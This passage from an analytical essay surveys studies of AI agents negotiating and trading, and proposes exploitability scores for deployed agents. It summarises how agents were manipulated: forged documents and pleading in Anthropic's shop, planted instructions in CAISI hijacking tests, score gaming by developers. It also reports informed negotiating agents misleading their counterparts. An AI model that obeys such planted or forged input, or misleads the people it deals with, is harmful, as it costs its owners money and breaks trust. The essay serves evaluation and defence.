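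Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to write down what it would give and what it would request in return. The deals became no more efficient, and the share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler setting. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Two copies of a model haggled over a cheap item, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round both sides named a price, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations both sides knew each other's limits, and in others one side or both knew only a range.

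With all five models, the better-informed side captured only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, whereas economic theory predicts that it will capture most of it. If the seller would accept as little as \$1.50 for the rice and the buyer would pay up to \$2.50, an even split means a price of \$2. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's average results, the price would be about \$1.79 when only the seller knew both limits and about \$2.18 when only the buyer did.

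Another model rated the conversations for honesty and trust. The informed agents rarely told outright lies but regularly misled. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted \$1.29 called \$1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but they came out ahead, so their trust can't explain the informed agents' losses. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side set an extreme opening price and the informed side moved toward it. If so, an adversary may need only an extreme first offer to profit from these models.

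### Simulated and real markets

Bargainers can also waste value that neither side gets. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The same model plays buyers and sellers, and the contracts cover price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models usually reached a deal, but left 33 to 43 per cent of the possible joint surplus unclaimed. For instance, a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease might miss the chance to accept one in return for lower rent. This loss isn't exploitation, because nobody took the surplus from the agents, but a skilled counterparty could find such trades and keep most of the gain.

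AgenticPay also included a small test in which a scripted adversarial buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause to the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers based on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a simulated market where agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. The agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. A business with a worse offer could therefore profit by answering first, though the habit does no harm when the proposals are equally good. The agents also chose worse when searches returned a hundred results instead of three, and customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Fake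 awards and invented reviews hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they drew extra payments from the small models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Selling agents can also settle too early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller had a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers with secret budgets. General-purpose models focused on the highest bidder so far and often failed to look for one with a larger budget.

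Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) puts a price on the difference between a strong agent and a weak one. Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in four parallel markets. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. On average, the same item sold for \$2.68 more when Opus was the seller and cost \$2.45 less when Opus was the buyer, while the median price was only \$12. One broken folding bike sold for \$65 with Opus as the seller and \$38 with Haiku. (The employees exchanged goods only for deals from a market in which everyone had Opus.)

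People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. An owner's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is losing money.

### Shops with mischievous customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without research. It also did not accept an offer of \$100 for a six-pack of soft drinks available online for \$15. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it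 would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better business software and another agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the chief executive arrived, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. An employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

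Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* had more success with their own copy of the shop. One showed Claudius a forged document in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

An agent can also lose money without any adversary. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Gemini agent called Mona spent more than \$16,000 of its \$21,000 budget in the first weeks of running a Stockholm café, while taking in \$5,700. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the model often cost as much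 as the day's revenue.

Newer models also lost money in a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses with \$1,000 apiece, and all 15 made a loss. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of \$89 per business, but it sold nothing and limited its losses by hardly trading. A firm's overall profit or loss is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable its agent is.

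### What a consistency test would detect

The losses have at least five causes, and tests for money pumps and Dutch books would detect only some of them:

| Cause | Example | Would either test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent preferences | Paying more than one's own limit | Yes, a money pump test would |
| Weak play | Opening close to one's limit | Not if the agent respects its limits |
| False information | Accepting a forged board decision | No |
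| Social pressure | Giving discounts to customers who plead | Only if the test includes the pleading |
| Planted instructions | Paying the wrong business | No |

None of these studies tested for circular preferences. The clearest inconsistency they found is an agent offering more than its own limit. If the item is on sale elsewhere at that limit, a trader can buy it there, sell it to the agent for more and repeat. A money pump test could also have detected the problem with Claudius's trade in metal cubes, since anyone who was both its supplier and its customer could have sold it cubes and bought them back for less. Claudius did not know its costs, but the test detects a losing round trip whatever the cause.

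An agent can bargain badly without ever making a losing trade. Suppose an agent values a lamp at \$50 and never pays more than that or sells for less. By its own valuation, no trade leaves it worse off, so no series of trades can either. It could still pay \$49.99 for every lamp whose seller would have taken \$30. A money pump test would detect the influence of opening offers only if they changed the agent's \$50 limit. A trader could then sell the agent the lamp after a high opening offer and buy it back for less after a low one.

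An agent that believes a lie can still have coherent credences, as the dogmatic forecaster does, and so pass a Dutch book test. These tests also usually bar the adversary from using knowledge the agent lacks, which would exclude a liar.

Social pressure can create a money pump if it changes the agent's prices. A customer could get a discount by pleading in one conversation, then sell the item back at the normal price in another. A test that describes the item in neutral language would miss this. Neutral questions similarly miss the incoherent probabilities that a stray remark about coffee can produce. Instructions planted by others can also redirect an agent's payments, as happened to some weaker models in Magentic Marketplace, and neither test covers this.

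### When a concession is not a loss

Some agents give money away because their owners want them to. One participant in Anthropic's market wanted colleagues to see him as nice, not as a haggler, so a low price from his agent may have been what he asked for. Owners' wishes can't explain the gap between Opus and Haiku, because each person's instructions were the same whichever model they got. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café but also to be friendly and easygoing, so it is unclear how much a free coffee should count against the agent.

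The same difficulty affects the laboratory studies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told the rice buyer that it wanted a good deal but was willing to pay a bit for convenience, then scored it only on price. Measuring an agent's losses requires knowing beforehand what its owner would give up for goodwill or a quick sale. Payments above a limit the owner has set are much easier to classify.

### Adversaries that learn

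Most of the adversaries in these studies don't look for weaknesses in the agent they face. The begging and insulting sellers follow fixed instructions, and in AgenticPay and the studies of cars and groceries, each agent bargains with a copy of its own model. Their gains, like the winnings of the poker probe, are therefore lower bounds on what a determined adversary could take. The newspaper reporters, who were free to try one trick after another, emptied the machine.

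Two training experiments suggest how much larger the losses could be. In Liu and colleagues' Amazon study, the ordinary seller stayed fixed while the buyer trained against it, so the buyer was in effect an attacker, like the programs that beat a frozen KataGo. The buyer took 84 per cent of the surplus in its deals with that seller, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a seller for profit against an unchanged buyer, both based on Qwen3-8B. In the more successful version, training raised the average price by 47 per cent of the surplus, to more than the item was worth to the buyer, so the buyer would have done better on average by refusing to trade. Qwen3-8B is a small model and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may resist better.

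## Exploitability as a standard for deployed agents

Being unexploitable is not enough to make an agent rational. Nobody can money-pump an agent that refuses every optional trade, because a money pump needs a victim who trades. Such an agent would have done better than the small model that overpaid the seller trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. But it also never buys anything, so its owner would do just as well without it.

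Refusing to act can also lead to losses. A poker player who always folds still loses the forced bets, and a company whose agent never orders paper eventually runs out. Coherent beliefs can still be unreasonable, as with the dogmatic forecaster, who passes every Dutch book test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the role of preferences in AI research, notes that expected utility theory can describe even an "agent" that does nothing at all.

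An exploitability score therefore needs a companion score for what the agent achieves when nobody is attacking it. Suppose agent A earns its owner \$8 per deal with ordinary counterparties but loses \$40 per deal to the best attacker, while agent B earns \$5 and loses \$10. If a fraction q of all deals are with the best attacker, A is the better choice when

8(1 − q) − 40q > 5(1 − q) − 10q,

which means when q is below 1/11. B is better than an agent that refuses every deal as long as q is below 1/3. An owner who expects few attackers should choose the more exploitable agent, but can't work that out from either score alone.

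*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes measuring an action's rational value loss, the amount by which it falls short of a perfectly rational action. This measure doesn't involve an adversary, and an agent that refuses every deal scores badly on it whenever a good one is available. But evaluators usually can't calculate the expected loss of a deployed agent, because they would need to know the environment it will meet. The average loss over past deals is easier to calculate, but those deals may not have involved any skilled attackers.

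### The argument from capability

Being unexploitable might still be necessary for rationality, or at least for competence. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument of this kind about AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans. It has three premises:

1. An adversary can exploit any agent that violates one of the four axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable.
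3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that capable systems will satisfy the axioms and so act as if they maximize expected utility. The third gives a reason to care about this conclusion. The argument for the second premise is that developers, market competition and eventually AI systems themselves will push AI strongly toward competence, and that exploitable behavior interferes with competence.

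Bales rejects all three premises, the first because nobody has found a true money pump against violations of continuity. There is only a near-pump, in which an agent pays a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk, and Bales doubts that adversaries could make much use of it. Suppose a system places infinite value on some outcome, and a stranger promises to bring it about for £100. The system would still have to assess whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more to bring about that outcome if spent elsewhere.

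He is less skeptical about completeness, and suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences does work for the purpose of modeling AI behavior, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. Thornley holds that an agent can escape the pump by remembering what it has turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees with Thornley and also argues that rationality doesn't require completeness.

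The third premise fails because any behavior can count as maximizing expected utility. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump, but perhaps the agent values a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted. The theory is informative only if one restricts what the agent could plausibly want.

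### Is immunity worth the cost?

Bales's case against the second premise matters most for deployed agents. He argues that immunity to exploitation has fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than it seems to.

An agent gains nothing from immunity to purely hypothetical adversaries. To exploit a system's circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone would have to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral to trade. Bales points out that successful institutions have the same weakness. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet their companies thrive. A democracy's choices can also form a cycle as one government replaces another.

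The comparison with boards is limited because a board makes few decisions, its members remember what they decided last month, and no outsider can offer it a hundred swaps in an afternoon. An AI agent that answers messages from strangers may lack all of these protections. An adversary can also easily practice on another copy of the same model. Bales acknowledges that access to a system's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

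He also argues that consistent preferences offer little protection, because most people who take advantage of others do it by lying, threatening or knowing more about the market, rather than by using money pumps. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers had language models answer questions by searching a simulated internet. When they put one false article at the top of the search results, the accuracy of GPT-5, now an older model, fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, although thousands of truthful articles were still available. The attack doesn't depend on the model having inconsistent preferences.

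Making a system more consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on other improvements, such as a better understanding of the stock market, which might protect it from more losses. Some evidence suggests that accuracy should come first. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model to forecast real events also made its probabilities more consistent, although the training didn't aim at consistency.

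Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, studied a kind of inconsistency that affects systems that learn. A coherent model's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose an agent with \$110 gives a claim a probability of 60 per cent, but expects that after reading tomorrow's report it will on average say 50 per cent. A trader can exploit it in three steps:

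1. The trader sells the agent 100 one-dollar bets on the claim for \$60.
2. The trader pays the agent \$50 for a promise to hand over, after the report, \$1 for each percentage point of its new probability. The agent considers this fair, since it expects to pay \$50 on average.
3. After the report, the agent keeps its promise, and the trader buys back the bets at the agent's new price. The two payments cancel.

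The agent loses \$10 whatever the report says. The trader can't safely do more business with it, because the new probability could be as high as 100 per cent, and the agent would then need all of its remaining \$100 to keep the promise. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of an agent's wealth that a trader can take for certain in this way is

D / (1 + D),

where D is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its expected future one. For a yes-or-no claim, D is just the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.1, so the share is 1/11.

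Reason and colleagues studied decisions about which data to collect next, not trading. Several standard formulas for choosing data always agree if the model is coherent. With every approximate model they tested, the formulas disagreed on a substantial share of decisions, and more incoherent models were more open to such disagreement. But the harm from the disagreements depended mainly on how accurate the model was. They therefore call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict".

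Meeting this standard also takes a lot of computation. An agent that tracks only 30 yes-or-no facts about the world has to consider about a billion possible states. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of treating agents as utility maximizers. Even working out which option one prefers can be hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who prefers road networks on which a salesperson can visit every town without traveling more than a certain distance. To find out which of two networks they prefer, they may have to solve the traveling salesman problem, which is famously difficult.

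The last drawback Bales describes applies to an AI system with circular preferences that is helping to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to change one of these preferences, perhaps so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then sometimes pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system considers A worse.

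### Approximate and local immunity

The best replies to Bales weaken the second premise, and he offers several of them himself. A system could approximate an expected utility maximizer as closely as its computing power allows. It could be consistent only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or only where someone is likely to exploit it. A system that deals mostly with people, for example, might be immune only to the schemes people can carry out. At the very least, the threat of exploitation should push developers to build more consistent systems.

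Approximate consistency alone doesn't limit an agent's total losses. If each of an agent's comparisons is within one cent of a consistent set of values, no swap can cost it more than a cent. But a trader who can make 10,000 swaps a day could still take up to \$100 daily. To limit the total, the owner also has to cap the number of swaps or keep a record of them, which the agent checks for cycles.

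Local immunity is a more promising standard. An agent that buys office supplies needs consistent preferences about paper and toner at the prices and quantities suppliers can offer, but it doesn't need a settled view on whether to risk sudden death for a candy bar. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends judging systems by resource rationality, which is how well they use their limited computing power. By this standard, an agent can reasonably keep a weakness that would cost \$500 to remove and would lose it only \$50 in total.

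An agent doesn't have to be unexploitable by everyone to be rational. Bales's objections count against that requirement, but the agent's owner can still reasonably measure how much the adversaries it will actually meet could take from it, and decide which losses are worth preventing.

### What a score has to state

An exploitability score means little unless readers know whose losses it counts. For a language model, the agent could be the model itself, a single conversation (as Goldstein suggests), or everything that spends from the same account. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers as a weather forecaster and as a stock trader. But if two conversations draw on the same account, an outside trader can profit from their disagreement. An owner who wants to know about losses should therefore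 treat everything that spends from that account as one agent.

Judging deployed agents by their exploitability also avoids a philosophical difficulty. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text is neither rational nor irrational, much like a toaster, because nothing in it aims at truth. Further training for truthfulness can give a model real beliefs, which ought to be consistent. Even then, a contradiction might be a failure of reason or a faithful copy of contradictory training text. The owner of an exploitable agent loses the same money either way, and so has reason to fix it without first settling whether it has beliefs.

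The adversary's access and budget can greatly change the result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads. Against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while an attack the testers designed for this model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. On a set of five harmful tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

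The standard also needs to state which moves the adversary may make, since an agent that resists clever offers may give in to pleading or a forged document. It needs to state the unit of loss as well. CAISI's success rate counts every hijacked task equally, but CAISI warns that the tasks differ greatly in the harm they do. One of the five tasks only made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another made it email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average over the two kinds of task would hide this difference in harm, which most owners want to know about.

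Evaluators should also measure losses against a baseline, normally what would happen if the agent didn't take part. Finally, they should state whether the score is a lower bound, from an attack that someone has found, or an upper bound, from a proof. A proof may be infeasible for a language model but simple for the software around it. For example, a payment system that can't release more than \$500 a day limits the daily loss of money to \$500, whatever someone persuades the model to do.

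### A purchasing agent, scored

Here is how the list might look for an imaginary agent that buys office supplies. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | A language model, its instructions, a shared record of purchases and one company account, all unchanged during the test |
| Adversary's access | Knows the model and its instructions, except the price limits |
| Adversary's budget | \$2,000 of computing and 500 practice conversations |
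| Permitted moves | Offers, bluffs, pleading and insults, in any number of conversations, but no forged documents or hidden instructions |
| Unit of loss | Dollars lost per \$1,000 spent |
| Baseline | Buying the same items from a catalogue at fixed prices |
| Lower bound | \$60, from the best attack found |
| Upper bound | \$130, from limits in the payment software |
| Companion score | A saving of \$40 per \$1,000 with ordinary suppliers |

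To get the lower bound, the testers take the attack that did best in earlier conversations and run it again in 200 new ones. The company overpays by an average of \$60 per \$1,000 in the new conversations. The retest is necessary because the best result from many attempts is usually partly due to luck. CAISI took a similar precaution by testing its attacks on tasks it hadn't used to develop them.

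The upper bound follows from the payment software, which rejects any item that isn't on the company's shopping list and any price more than 15 per cent above the catalogue price. The worst permitted purchase therefore costs \$115 for goods worth \$100, a loss of \$15 for every \$115 spent, or about \$130 per \$1,000. This assumes that suppliers deliver what they sell.

The company can now decide whether to use the agent or the catalogue. If adversaries receive a fraction q of its spending, the agent saves money on average when 40(1 − q) exceeds the loss per \$1,000 times q. Under the best attack found, this holds when q is below 40 per cent. The upper bound on the loss guarantees it when q is below about 24 per cent. A company that buys mostly from suppliers it knows should use the agent, even though an attacker can exploit it.

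Changing an entry can change the answer substantially. If the agent could also sell goods, a trader might sell it toner for \$115, buy the toner back for \$1 and repeat until the account was empty. The upper bound would then be close to \$1,000. If the baseline were a skilled human buyer who saves \$80 per \$1,000, an attack that had counted as a \$60 loss would count as a \$140 loss.

### Scores without an adversary

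Finding attacks takes time and money. Andrews proposes scores that researchers can calculate from a model's answers alone, without a live adversary or knowledge of which answers are correct. The scores are based on representation theorems, under which behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective could explain it. If a model's answers satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality.

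Andrews recommends three scores. The first, for probabilities, is the arbitrage profit. The second, for purchases, is how far Afriat's efficiency index falls below 1. Afriat's index doesn't jump as the money pump index can, but it can be a perfect 1 even though the choices contradict each other if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the one bought. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability 1.

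The third score tests whether beliefs and preferences fit together. Suppose one contract pays \$1 if it rains on a certain day and another pays \$1 if it stays dry. An agent makes two purchases, with no news about the weather in between:

| | Price of rain contract | Price of dry contract | Budget | Rain contracts bought | Dry contracts bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | \$0.60 | \$0.40 | \$100 | 110 | 85 |
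| Second purchase | \$0.40 | \$0.60 | \$200 | 170 | 220 |

These purchases pass the test for consistent preferences. The agent could have afforded the first bundle when it bought the second, but not the second when it bought the first, so its choices form no cycle and Afriat's index is 1.

But the agent bought more of the more expensive contract both times. For someone who maximizes expected utility and doesn't seek risk, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least 60 per cent likely, and the second only if dry weather is at least 60 per cent likely, so no single belief can justify both.

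The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition in 2015. It applies to sets of comparisons between a larger payoff and a smaller one, where each possible outcome and each purchase appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. Each comparison gives a ratio, which is the price of the contract with the larger payoff divided by the price of the other. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1, but here it is (0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.40) = 2.25.

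To turn this into a score, Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In both purchases the smaller payoff is about 77 per cent of the larger (85/110 = 170/220), so the index is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.23.

Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to language models, but other research suggests they might fail it. Yamin and colleagues (2026), whom Andrews cites, found that models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their decisions.

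These scores specify some of the items on the list precisely. The agent is a model in one fixed role, and the moves are bets or purchases at known prices. The result is exact for the questions asked, but only a lower bound on what an adversary might find by asking other questions. The scores take so little computation that a developer can recalculate them after every change to a model. But they detect only inconsistency, so the purchasing agent could score perfectly and still lose \$60 per \$1,000 to a supplier who bargains well.

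An agent's score also depends on the choice of axioms. The third test counts a preference for known odds over unknown ones as a violation, although many people show this preference with the urn in the Ellsberg paradox. Andrews notes that some owners may want an AI system to be cautious in this way, and that weaker axioms would allow it. Two evaluators could therefore score the same cautious agent differently without either making a mistake.

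### How to cheat

Once buyers start comparing agents by exploitability, developers will have a reason to improve the score by any available means. The easiest is to make the agent decline more offers. A developer could train a purchasing agent to reject any unusual offer, which would reduce its losses to attackers but also make it miss some good deals. The companion score would reveal this if the ordinary suppliers in the test sometimes made unusual offers.

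Vagueness is a subtler form of abstention. An agent that will pay at most \$20 for a lamp and sell it for no less than \$80 can't lose money on a round trip, but it will rarely trade. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a forecaster who says only that every probability is between 0 and 100 per cent. A test could require the agent to quote buying and selling prices within a fixed distance of each other. That would be unfair to an agent with real gaps in its preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should sometimes have such gaps because the people they serve do. Reporting the difference between the two prices next to the score is probably better.

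A developer could also explain losses away, for example by claiming that an agent that bought back its own toner at a loss values toner more on Thursdays. Bales's apple trader shows that such an excuse is always available. The tester therefore needs the owner's valuations in writing before the test begins.

The most likely form of cheating may be unintentional. Developers fix the attacks they know about, which improves the score even if slightly different attacks still work, as Tseng and colleagues found with KataGo. CAISI found that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but not new ones. A fair test needs new attackers, with a stated budget, who start only after the developer has finished the defense.

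Andrews suggests something similar for consistency tests, with a second model generating new problems based on where the first has done badly. Researchers should also ask each question in several wordings and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. This makes it harder for a model to pass by memorizing the test.

### Official testing

Government testers already use parts of this approach. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people tried more than 250,000 times to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always harder to attack.

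In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. Testers assembling a fixed set of attacks should therefore collect them from the most robust models.

These tests specify the agent, the permitted moves and roughly how much effort the attackers made. They count successful attacks instead of money lost, so an owner can't use them to compare an agent's losses with its earnings. That is reasonable for stolen passwords and deleted files, which are hard to price, but a purchasing agent's losses can be measured in money. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI asked for case studies and recommendations on the security of AI agents by March 9, partly to help it develop better ways of measuring that security.
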